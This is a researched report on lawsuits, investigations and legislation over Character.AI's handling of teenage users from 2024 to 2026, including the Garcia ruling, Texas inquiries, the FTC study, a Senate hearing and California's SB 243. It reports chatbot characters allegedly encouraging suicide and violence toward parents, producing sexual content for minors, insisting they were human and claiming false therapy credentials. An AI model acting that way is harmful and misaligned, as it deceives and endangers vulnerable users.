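# Legal and regulatory pressure on Character.AI's content policies, 2024–2025

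## The first lawsuits and the Texas investigation, October 2024 to early 2025

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people talk with AI characters. Some characters imitate celebrities or come from films, books and television. Users invent the others by writing a name, a greeting and a description, and can publish them for anyone to talk to. The company behind the service, Character Technologies, Inc., is based in California. Many of the service's users were teenagers. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the company went from adding safeguards for them to barring them from open-ended chat, the free conversation with characters that was the core of the service. During the same period, families sued the company, the attorney general of Texas investigated it, and the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and California's legislature examined companion chatbots. The dates of some changes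 are inconsistent with this pressure having caused them.

### The company, its users and its rules

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, had built chatbots at Google and left in November 2021 after Google declined to release their work to the public. They launched it in September 2022. In August 2024, Google rehired both men and licensed the company's language model in a deal that PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* put at $2.7 billion. When Character.AI faced its first lawsuits that autumn, its former general counsel, Dominic Perella, was interim chief executive.

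The New York Times' *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide* reports that Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, declined to say how many of its users were minors. He said only that "Gen Z and younger millennials" made up a significant portion. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives 2025 figures of 20 million monthly users and an average of 80 minutes a day in chats. Most of those users were Gen Z or younger, but Gen Z includes people in their twenties, so the figures don't show how many were minors.

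"Content policy" here can mean the written rules (the terms of service and the Community Guidelines), the models and filters that determine what a character produces, or the limits on who may use which feature. Legal and regulatory pressure did not affect all three equally.

Before October 2024, Character.AI's written rules already prohibited glorifying suicide and self-harm and any depiction of child sexual abuse. The company had last updated its terms more than a year earlier. Enforcement was less strict than the rules. In November 2024, Harrison Dupré found characters on all of these themes, which she described in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*. One, whose public profile described a sexual predator, had logged over 80,000 conversations and remained online after she reported it to the company.

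The filters also let sexual content through. In August 2024, lawyers preparing the first lawsuit opened an account as a 13-year-old and talked for just under an hour with characters that the service recommended. In one conversation, they typed 80 words and the bot produced 4,135, much of it sexual. A pop-up appeared eight times saying that the filter had stopped a reply, but the sexual content continued. The lawyers described this test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024). They were choosing examples to win a case, but Harrison Dupré independently found the same failure. A small line on the chat screen stated that everything characters say is made up.

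The app had almost no limits on access. Users typed in a birth date, and the test account got through with one that made its owner 13 that day. According to the same complaint, the app had a 12+ rating in Apple's store until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+ and the company tightened its filters, before any family had sued. Children then left one-star reviews complaining that they could no longer get in.

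### Megan Garcia's complaint and the October changes

Megan Garcia, of Orlando, Florida, filed suit on 22 October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide on 28 February that year, aged 14. By her account, he began using Character.AI in April 2023. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. He slept badly, got in trouble for being late, and paid the $9.99 monthly subscription with his snack money. A therapist who saw him five times at the end of 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but did not know that he used the service.

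Most of his conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Many were sexual, and he wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one character, Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleges that when he raised suicide with that character, the bot kept returning to the subject. According to GZERO Media's summary of the family's claim, it never dropped the role or pointed him to a helpline. His parents took away his phone on 23 February. Five days later he found it and exchanged a last few messages with the bot, which urged him to "come home" to it moments before he died.

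Garcia's lawyers built the case mainly on product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm caused by defective products, but also claimed negligence and deceptive trade practices. A defective design claim requires describing a better design, so the complaint also set out the changes the lawyers wanted. These included more prominent disclaimers, real warnings to parents and children, and limiting adult material to adults. They also wanted the company to remove features that make a bot seem human, such as first-person pronouns, stutters, and the animated dots that suggest somebody is typing. If Garcia won, a court could award damages and order changes. No court had ordered anything as of October 2024. The judge denied the motion to dismiss in May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*.

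Character.AI published a list of safety changes on the day Garcia filed suit. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) mentions features for minors and proactive moderation of characters. The company promised to adjust its models to reduce the amount of sensitive or suggestive material under-18s would see, better detect rule-breaking conversations, revise the disclaimer, and notify users who had been chatting for an hour. It also described a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases.

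To judge whether the lawsuit caused a change, it helps to ask whether the change came after the pressure, whether it matches what somebody demanded, whether the company gave the pressure as its reason, and whether something else could explain it.

The timing of the safety features Character.AI listed in October is ambiguous. They would have taken too long to design for the lawsuit's filing itself to have prompted them. But Ruoti was answering questions from The New York Times about Sewell's death before the story ran, so the company knew that trouble was coming. GZERO Media also reported the company's statement that it had added protections over the previous six months, including a suicide-line pop-up, which places the pop-up after Sewell's death and possibly well before his mother's suit.

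Character.AI promised the better disclaimers and reduced sexual content for minors that Garcia's lawyers had asked for. It did nothing about their demands concerning first-person pronouns and typing dots, though a role-play service could hardly give up the pronouns. The blog post did not mention the death, but TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* noted that the company linked to the post from a message of condolence to the family on X. Linking the two comes close to admitting that the death prompted the changes.

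The other explanations are harder to dismiss. The July 2024 rating change shows that the company could tighten its rules without an apparent threat of a lawsuit. Garcia's lawyers suggest that the motive was the coming deal with Google, but they offer no direct evidence. Press coverage is a more likely explanation for the changes in the weeks after the suit. Futurism, where Harrison Dupré works, later credited the company's safety updates to "litigation and Futurism's reporting." Futurism has an interest in crediting its own work, but lawyers for other families, who had no such interest, also wrote that the company added some protections only after Futurism had contacted it.

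On 13 November 2024 the company issued a second set of promises, a roadmap called "The Next Chapter". *Character.AI Unveils Future Roadmap* (Wang, 2024) lists a separate AI model with stricter guidelines for users under 18. Harrison Dupré pointed out that the company gave no firm dates. She also found that the suicide-line pop-up from October rarely appeared, even when testers explicitly said they intended to kill themselves.

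### The Texas families' suit

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) identifies the children as J.F., a 17-year-old boy, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl who was nine when she first used the service, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). J.F.'s mother alleges that characters encouraged him to harm himself, turned him against his family and told him that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time. B.R.'s mother alleges that the service exposed her daughter to sexual content inappropriate for her age. The families asked for more than Garcia had, seeking a court order to take the whole service offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. Their list of safer designs began with restricting the product to adults and also included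 parental controls.

Their lawyers had also checked whether the company had kept its October promises. By 3 November it had replaced the old disclaimer with a longer one saying that the character was an AI chatbot and not a real person. The text was now white instead of orange, but its size and position were unchanged. When a tester asked a character about the new wording, the bot insisted that it was a real person and suggested that the notice might be something new the company was testing.

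### Ken Paxton's investigations

On 12 December 2024, three days after the families sued, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation into Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Coverage tied the announcement to the new lawsuit. Smalley, in *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies*, identified Character.AI as the company behind the chatbot that had suggested a teenager kill his parents. Paxton's announcement concerned privacy and safety practices for minors under two state laws, and did not mention the families or the content of any conversation.

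The first of these laws, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, prohibits online services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on a child's account, according to Texas Attorney General Paxton's announcement. The announcement omits the part of the Act that would have mattered most for a chatbot, a duty to keep known minors away from material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and similar harms. The Act included this duty when it passed, but Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it on 30 August 2024, two days before the Act took effect, because it probably violated the First Amendment. In February 2025 he blocked further parts, including limits on advertising aimed at minors, which left Paxton with the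 rules on data and parental tools.

The other law, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, requires companies to tell people what data they collect and to get consent before using sensitive information. For children, a parent must give that consent. The law's special rules for children stop at age 13, so they do not cover most teenagers on Character.AI, although Paxton described the law as protecting minors.

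Paxton asserted that the protections of both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products". This is true in the sense that a chatbot company holds a great deal of intimate data about its users, but it does not follow that either law governs what a character may say to a 15-year-old. Even whether SCOPE applies to Character.AI is open to argument, since the Act covers services on which users interact socially with one another, and people on Character.AI mostly interact with software.

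Paxton could demand documents as part of the investigation, but he could force a change in the product only by winning a lawsuit or obtaining a settlement. The threat of a lawsuit was credible because he had secured $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition data in July and sued TikTok under SCOPE in October.

Paxton opened a second inquiry on 18 August 2025, into Character.AI and Meta, over chatbots that present themselves as mental health services. He relied on the state's consumer protection law against deceptive marketing, which applies much more directly to what a character says than the laws behind his first inquiry. A bot that claims a professional licence is making a false statement to a customer, however the company handles the customer's data. The Texas families' lawyers had already documented the problem in a test on 29 November 2024, when a character called "Psychotherapist"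 claimed a master's degree and 14 years of practice and offered therapy to a user in Texas. Paxton had not sued Character.AI as a result of either inquiry when the company closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025.

### The teen measures and the parental reports

Character.AI announced its most substantial changes so far on the same day as Paxton's first investigation.

| Date | Pressure | Character.AI's action |
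|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues in Florida | First list of safety changes |
| 13 November 2024 | Futurism reports on suicide and predator characters | Roadmap promises a separate under-18 model |
| 9 December 2024 | Two families sue in Texas | |
| 12 December 2024 | Paxton announces his investigation | Teen model and related measures |
| 25 March 2025 | | Weekly reports for parents |
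| 18 August 2025 | Paxton opens the mental health inquiry | |

The main change was a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* also describes several smaller measures. Minors lost the ability to edit a bot's replies, which had let users add material the filter would have blocked. References to suicide or self-harm would trigger the helpline pop-up. A notice would appear after an hour's session, and fuller disclaimers would replace the old line about everything being made up. Characters with names like "therapist" or "doctor" would carry an extra warning not to rely on them for professional advice. Paxton opened an inquiry into the same issue eight months later.

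Paxton's announcement cannot have caused these changes. *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (Axios, 2024) reports that the company said it had developed the teen model "in the past month", and the company had already promised the model in November. The same dates rule out the Texas families' suit as the origin, although three days was long enough for the company to bring its announcement forward. Garcia's case and the press coverage of October and November remain plausible causes, because the notice after an hour of use addresses complaints about compulsive use and the disclaimers address complaints about bots that pass for human. Neither feature relates to SCOPE or the privacy act.

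The teen model could protect only users the company knew were teenagers, and the company still relied on the birth date that users entered. Perella also acknowledged a competing goal, telling Axios that a company that makes chatbots for entertainment wants them to be "fun to talk to".

On 25 March 2025, Character.AI launched Parental Insights, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). This weekly email tells parents how much time their teenager spends on the service per day on average, which characters the teenager talks with most, and how long they spend with each. The launch came three months after the Texas investigation began, and the SCOPE Act requires parental tools, so it initially seems a better example of Texan influence.

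If Character.AI designed Parental Insights to satisfy SCOPE, the feature fell well short. SCOPE calls for tools that let parents manage an account's privacy settings, but Parental Insights doesn't let them manage anything. *Character.ai can now tell parents which bots their kid is talking to* explains that the feature is optional and that the teenager switches it on, so a 14-year-old who wants to keep the habit private can leave it off. Parents do not see the conversations either, as Waters (2025) also notes in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*.

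The idea did not begin with Paxton either. Ruoti told Axios in December that parental controls were already in development, and the Texas families had listed them among their safer designs. SCOPE had been in force since September 2024, so the statute could have prompted the work without any investigation, but the company said nothing to suggest that it did. Given the dates, Paxton could at most have had some influence on how quickly the reports arrived. A group of US senators could have had even less, since they demanded information about the company's safety practices roughly a week after the launch, according to an article republished by Senator Welch's office.

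Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025 while both lawsuits were pending, told users in an introductory note that one of his top priorities was to make the safety filter "less overbearing". He wrote that it too often blocked perfectly harmless content. He gave CNN (2025) the example of vampire fan fiction that mentions blood.

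## The May 2025 ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI's first attempt to end Garcia's case failed before Anand took over. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a senior federal judge in Orlando, let all but one of Garcia's claims go forward. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment, which limits what courts may punish through damages as well as what legislatures may ban.

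### What the judge had to decide

A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request to end a lawsuit early because the claims fail in law even if the alleged facts are true. The judge hears no evidence, but assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it makes liability plausible. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore made no finding that Character.AI harmed Sewell Setzer.

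| Claim | Defendants' objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app is a service, not a product | Survives where it concerns the app's design |
| Negligence | They owed Sewell no duty | Survives: releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
| Negligence per se (breach of a Florida law on online sexual conduct) | The chats did not simulate sexual activity | Survives: neither side argued the point in any depth |
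| Failure to warn | Garcia does not allege that she usually read warnings | Survives: no authority requires her to |
| Deceptive trade practices | No deception harmed Sewell | Survives: Garcia alleges he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features for his money | Survives: too early to say whether the exchange was adequate |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed for good |

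The wrongful death claim also went forward. The emotional distress claim failed because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and require that the defendant either direct the conduct at the plaintiff or commit it in her presence. The conduct in this case took place in an app, without Garcia's knowledge. Losing this claim had little effect on her case because the claim did not concern how the company built the app.

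Some of the other claims survived only narrowly. Garcia argued that the company owed Sewell a duty because it controlled the app, but the Florida cases on preventing suicide depend on physical custody, such as a hospital's custody of a patient. Conway relied instead on a general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care. The negligence per se claim depended on a statute that prohibits simulating sexual activity live online for someone under 16. The two sides only asserted that the statute did or did not cover the chats, so a fuller argument later could have defeated the claim.

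### The free speech defence

Character Technologies mainly argued that its users have a right to receive what the characters produce, and that a judgment for Garcia would interfere with that right. This argument would have ended the whole case if it had succeeded. The company did not rely on its own rights or claim that a chatbot has rights.

Garcia replied that the company could not invoke other people's rights. Courts usually apply that rule but relax it for sellers. The Supreme Court, for example, let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set the minimum age for buying beer at 21 for men and 18 for women. Conway treated Character.AI the same way and let it argue on its users' behalf.

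The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it argued mostly by analogy. It compared talking to a character with talking to a computer-controlled character in a video game or to people on social media. The Supreme Court had protected video games in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) and the editorial choices of social media sites in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Conway answered that the company had to explain how its product resembled these, since the Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. In her view, the company never did so.

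Garcia wanted Conway to require proof that somebody intended to convey a message. Conway accepted the company's reply that courts developed that test for conduct, such as burning a flag, not for words. But she concluded that words, too, count as speech only if they are expressive.

Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody to decide whether Character.AI's output was expressive. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own choice. She asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all if the owners tell an AI tool to remove anything "hateful" and a language model determines what that covers. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of the language model, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it is speech "at this stage".

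Many reports overstated the decision as a ruling that chatbots have no speech protection. Courthouse News ran the headline *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). Mealey's, a legal newsletter, reported in *Judge* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech". NetChoice, a technology trade group that wanted a higher court to step in, described the ruling in much the same way. An Associated Press story on the Free Speech Center's website, however, kept the qualifier "at this stage".

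Conway left two questions open. She could still have found that the output is speech after seeing evidence of how the company trains and steers its models. She also did not consider whether the First Amendment would defeat Garcia's claims if the output is speech. Some speech, such as defamation, gets no protection. Garcia had argued that harmful output of the kind her son received would get none either, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Leaving these questions open was nearly as bad for the company as a loss, because its defence had failed to stop the case.

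### Design and expression

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Florida law does not define "product". The legal treatise that Florida courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and Dungeons & Dragons books.

Apps are harder to classify. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a person struck by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it. Conway adopted the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it.

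A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A lawyer could prove the defect without reading any messages, by showing that the app accepted whatever birth date children typed. Adding a check would change who can use the app without changing what the characters say.

The character's last messages urged Sewell to come home to it. A claim that those words were themselves a defective product would fail, as it would against the dialogue in a novel, but the words remain in the case as part of the harm. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so Garcia could show a jury what the character wrote while attributing the fault to the app's design.

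Some of the alleged defects are hard to classify as either design or content. Garcia complained that the company built human mannerisms into its characters, which stutter and say "Uhm", and that users could not exclude indecent content. But "Uhm" is part of what a character says, and nobody can judge a filter without looking at what it lets through. Conway counted both as design without explaining why. A month earlier, another federal judge had rejected a similar argument in a case against the game company Activision Blizzard. He said the argument was like forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that this didn't affect the book's content. His comparison is a good objection to Garcia's complaint about mannerisms, but it barely applies to her complaint about age checks.

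Conway's distinction also applied only to the product liability claims. The negligence per se claim depended on what characters wrote in sexual scenes, and the deceptive practices claim depended on characters insisting that they were real people. Garcia also complained that characters posed as licensed therapists, but she never alleged that Sewell believed the licences were real, so Conway based the deception claim on how human the characters seemed. Paxton took up the issue of false credentials in August 2025.

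### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia offered two theories of why Google was liable anyway, and Judge Conway allowed both to proceed.

One theory of liability treats Google like the supplier of a faulty part. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips that Google's cloud business provided. Conway noted that if the founders had only reused technology that Google had already made public, Google would not have been a supplier.

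The other theory is that Google knowingly helped. This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on at Google, including a concern that people would read too much meaning into its text. Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. The inference is indirect, since the research concerned an earlier model at Google rather than Character.AI's own. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that the court could not yet consider evidence from Google about what it had done to correct the problems since 2021.

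The assistance also had to be substantial. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that Twitter had not aided terrorists who used its service the same way everyone else did. Conway considered Google's case different because Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally, but Conway kept them in the case for the time being. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave the court no such power. Her lawyers relied on an exception for owners who dominate a company so completely, and misuse it so badly, that the law ignores the separation between them and the company. The complaint never named that theory, but it alleged that the two had personally written much of the code, set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. Conway gave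 Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the exception and allowed the founders to raise their objection again afterwards. They had done so by late August, as Mealey's reported in *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025).

### The objections and the attempt at an early appeal

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), by a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that Conway relied on the wrong opinion. Barrett, it argues, was writing about platforms that sort or remove other people's posts, and about whether that sorting expresses the owners' views, whereas Character.AI generates new words. The commentator also found it odd that Conway asked whether the company had made an editorial choice after accepting that the case was about users' right to receive speech. In the commentator's view, Brown resolves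 the question because chatbots use characters and dialogue. The user's part in the conversation doesn't change this, the commentator argues, since the Court noted in Brown that readers had been choosing their own plots in adventure books since at least 1969.

The argument about users' rights is the strongest of these. The Supreme Court has protected a right to receive material without asking whether the sender had rights of its own. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. But a person had written that propaganda, and the parties in Garcia disputed whether the right extends to words that no person composed.

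The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that chatbot output has human authors, because developers choose the training material and fine-tune the model towards the outputs they want, and users shape each reply with their prompts. It also pointed to people suing AI companies for defamation, arguing that a model's output cannot defame anyone if it is not speech. FIRE warned that if the First Amendment does not apply at all, the government could order chatbots to leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of their answers on military history.

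FIRE admitted in a footnote that the defendants had raised only users' rights, so part of its criticism concerned an argument they had not made to Judge Conway. It also warned about censorship as if she had held that chatbot output is not speech, when she had only declined to hold that it is.

Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, jointly filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that takes no position on who should win. The brief traces human choices through the making of a chatbot, starting with an early program called ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules for ELIZA's replies himself, but even he could not predict everything it would produce, because it often quoted the user. The groups argue that people can express themselves through a system without controlling each sentence.

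Both briefs supported the company's request for an early appeal. A defendant normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but a federal judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law that controls the case, if answering it could end the case sooner. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company called the issue novel and argued that the ruling could affect millions of Americans' access to information. FIRE added that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It noted that after a 1997 decision in favour of America Online, hundreds of courts adopted the same broad reading of the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

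Garcia's lawyers responded that a question can be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" even if answering it would do little to advance the lawsuit (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025). Conway refused to consider the outside briefs, which she found unhelpful (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025).

By mid-July she had refused the appeal as well. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons: the case would continue even if the company won on appeal, and the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. The second reason conflicts with FIRE's description of the issue as "pure, abstract law". Conway's view makes sense if the issue depends on how much of a character's output reflects choices by the people who built it, which has to be shown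 with evidence.

### What the ruling changed for the company

Conway did not order Character.AI to change anything, but the company had to answer the complaint by 10 June and then go through discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Garcia's lawyers could demand records of how many users were minors, a number that Ruoti had withheld from the press. If the case went to trial, a jury would read Sewell's last messages.

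The ruling also made some policy changes more useful than others. Rewriting the Community Guidelines would do little against a claim that the app never checked children's ages, especially as the rules already banned much of what the characters were producing. Better filters could help with the claims about sexual content. Age assurance, which means estimating or checking a user's age beyond asking for a birth date, would answer the clearest of the design claims, and keeping minors out of open-ended chat would go further. Both measures could reduce the number of future plaintiffs. Federal rules would also generally bar Garcia from using such changes as proof that the earlier design was defective.

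Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November, six months after the ruling. Before then, Anand was promising a less restrictive filter. The company removed Disney characters in September after a cease-and-desist letter from Disney, but that dispute was mainly over copyright and trademarks. The six-month delay makes it unlikely that the ruling alone forced the ban, though discovery and the approaching trial would have added to the pressure over time.

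### The 2026 settlement

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* lists Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google as the settling defendants and reports that they also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) places those cases in Texas, Colorado and New York and describes a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed final terms and court approval. The parties did not disclose what the defendants would pay. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat about six weeks earlier, so the families did not win that ban through the settlement.

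MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes requests to pause the cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. Both reports can be right, since a judge may respond to a request for a pause by closing the case.

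Because the case settled, no jury would decide whether the app was defective, and no appeals court would review Conway's reasoning. An Eleventh Circuit ruling would have bound federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Other judges may cite and follow Conway's order, but it does not bind them.

Whether chatbot output is speech was still an open question in the autumn of 2026. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both the view that all chatbot output is speech and the view that none of it is. In another federal case, a widow is suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect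 the company from the suit.

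## The Senate hearing, the FTC inquiry and California's SB 243, September and October 2025

While Garcia's lawyers gathered evidence, three public bodies took up companion chatbots within five weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Character.AI to answer questions, a Senate subcommittee heard from parents, and California enacted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Only the California law set rules for how the company ran its service, and it still let minors talk freely with characters.

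### The FTC's questions

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders to seven companies: Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. All three commissioners voted for them. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for studies that, as it put it, lack "a specific law enforcement purpose".

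The commission asked how each company tests its chatbots for harm before and after release, and how it limits children's use and protects them from harm. It also asked how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from the time people spend chatting, and use personal information from conversations. Other questions covered what the companies tell users and parents about the risks, and whether they comply with the federal children's privacy rule, which covers only children under 13. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also lists complaint handling among the topics.

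The FTC's question about how companies enforce their own community guidelines and age restrictions was especially awkward for Character.AI, whose guidelines had long prohibited much of what reporters and lawyers found on the service. An honest answer would describe the gap between its rules and its content to an agency that can sue companies for deceiving their customers.

A 6(b) order is compulsory, and a company that ignores one risks daily fines. But the order is not an accusation of lawbreaking, and the FTC cannot use the study itself to make a company change its product. To do that, it would have to win an enforcement case or negotiate a settlement. The answers can still help it decide whom to pursue. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the study would inform the commission's enforcement strategy, though he signalled a cautious approach at first.

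The companies had 45 days to answer, until 26 October if counted from the announcement. Three days after that date, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for minors. The company cited regulators' questions as one of its reasons, according to Fortune (2025).

The FTC's interest extended beyond Character.AI. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already urged the agency to study companion chatbots, citing reports that employees at some companies may have warned their employers that they were doing too little to protect young users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* credits parents' testimony to state legislatures and the Senate with prompting the investigations. The September hearing took place five days after the FTC announced its orders, so it cannot have prompted the FTC's inquiry.

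In June 2026, nine months after the orders, the FTC's report was still "forthcoming", so the public could not yet learn from it what Character.AI had told the commission. Ferguson presented the report as a source of evidence for lawmakers, whose debates MLex described as revolving around anecdotes and prominent incidents. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on a separate FTC investigation into the risks of AI more broadly.

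### The Senate hearing and the GUARD Act

On 16 September 2025 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it. Three of the witnesses were parents: Garcia; a Texas mother who was also suing Character.AI and testified as Jane Doe; and Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also testified, but no chatbot company did.

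A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot order a company to redesign an app. Both houses of Congress would have to pass a law to require that.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told the senators that she had not been able to read everything her son wrote in his last minutes. Her lawyers had seen the messages, but Character Technologies claimed them as confidential trade secrets. She said the company had no way of alerting an adult when Sewell wrote about suicide. She also cited public reports that users spend more than two hours a day with characters on average. The Decoder's figure is 80 minutes, though the two numbers may count different groups of users. Garcia spoke as a litigant, and no court had tested her account.

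Garcia made six requests of Congress:

- preserve the state product liability and consumer protection laws that let families sue
- prohibit chatbots from producing "romantic or sensual" output for children
- require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols
- stop companies from using trade secrets to keep children's data from their parents
- make clear that the First Amendment does not protect the exploitation of children through AI products
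- keep investigating the industry's business practices.

Garcia's lawsuit explains why the state laws came first. A federal statute could override those laws and leave families like hers without a claim. Congress has less power over the First Amendment, because courts decide what it protects. Garcia did not ask Congress to bar minors from companion chatbots.

On 28 October, Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the GUARD Act. According to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual content from minors or produce it for them. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025)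 reports that the disclosure would appear at the start of every conversation and again every 30 minutes.

The bill would have required Character.AI to do roughly what the company announced the next day. One day is too little time for the bill's announcement to have caused the decision, although the company could have known about Hawley's plans earlier.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22-0 on 30 April 2026, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language was too broad. In May the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington.

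The GUARD Act also faces competition from four other proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots, which a Senate committee advanced in August 2026. That set up a conflict with a package the House had already passed (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). If the GUARD Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

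### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations.

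SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by its purpose, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well. Character.AI easily meets it. The law exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

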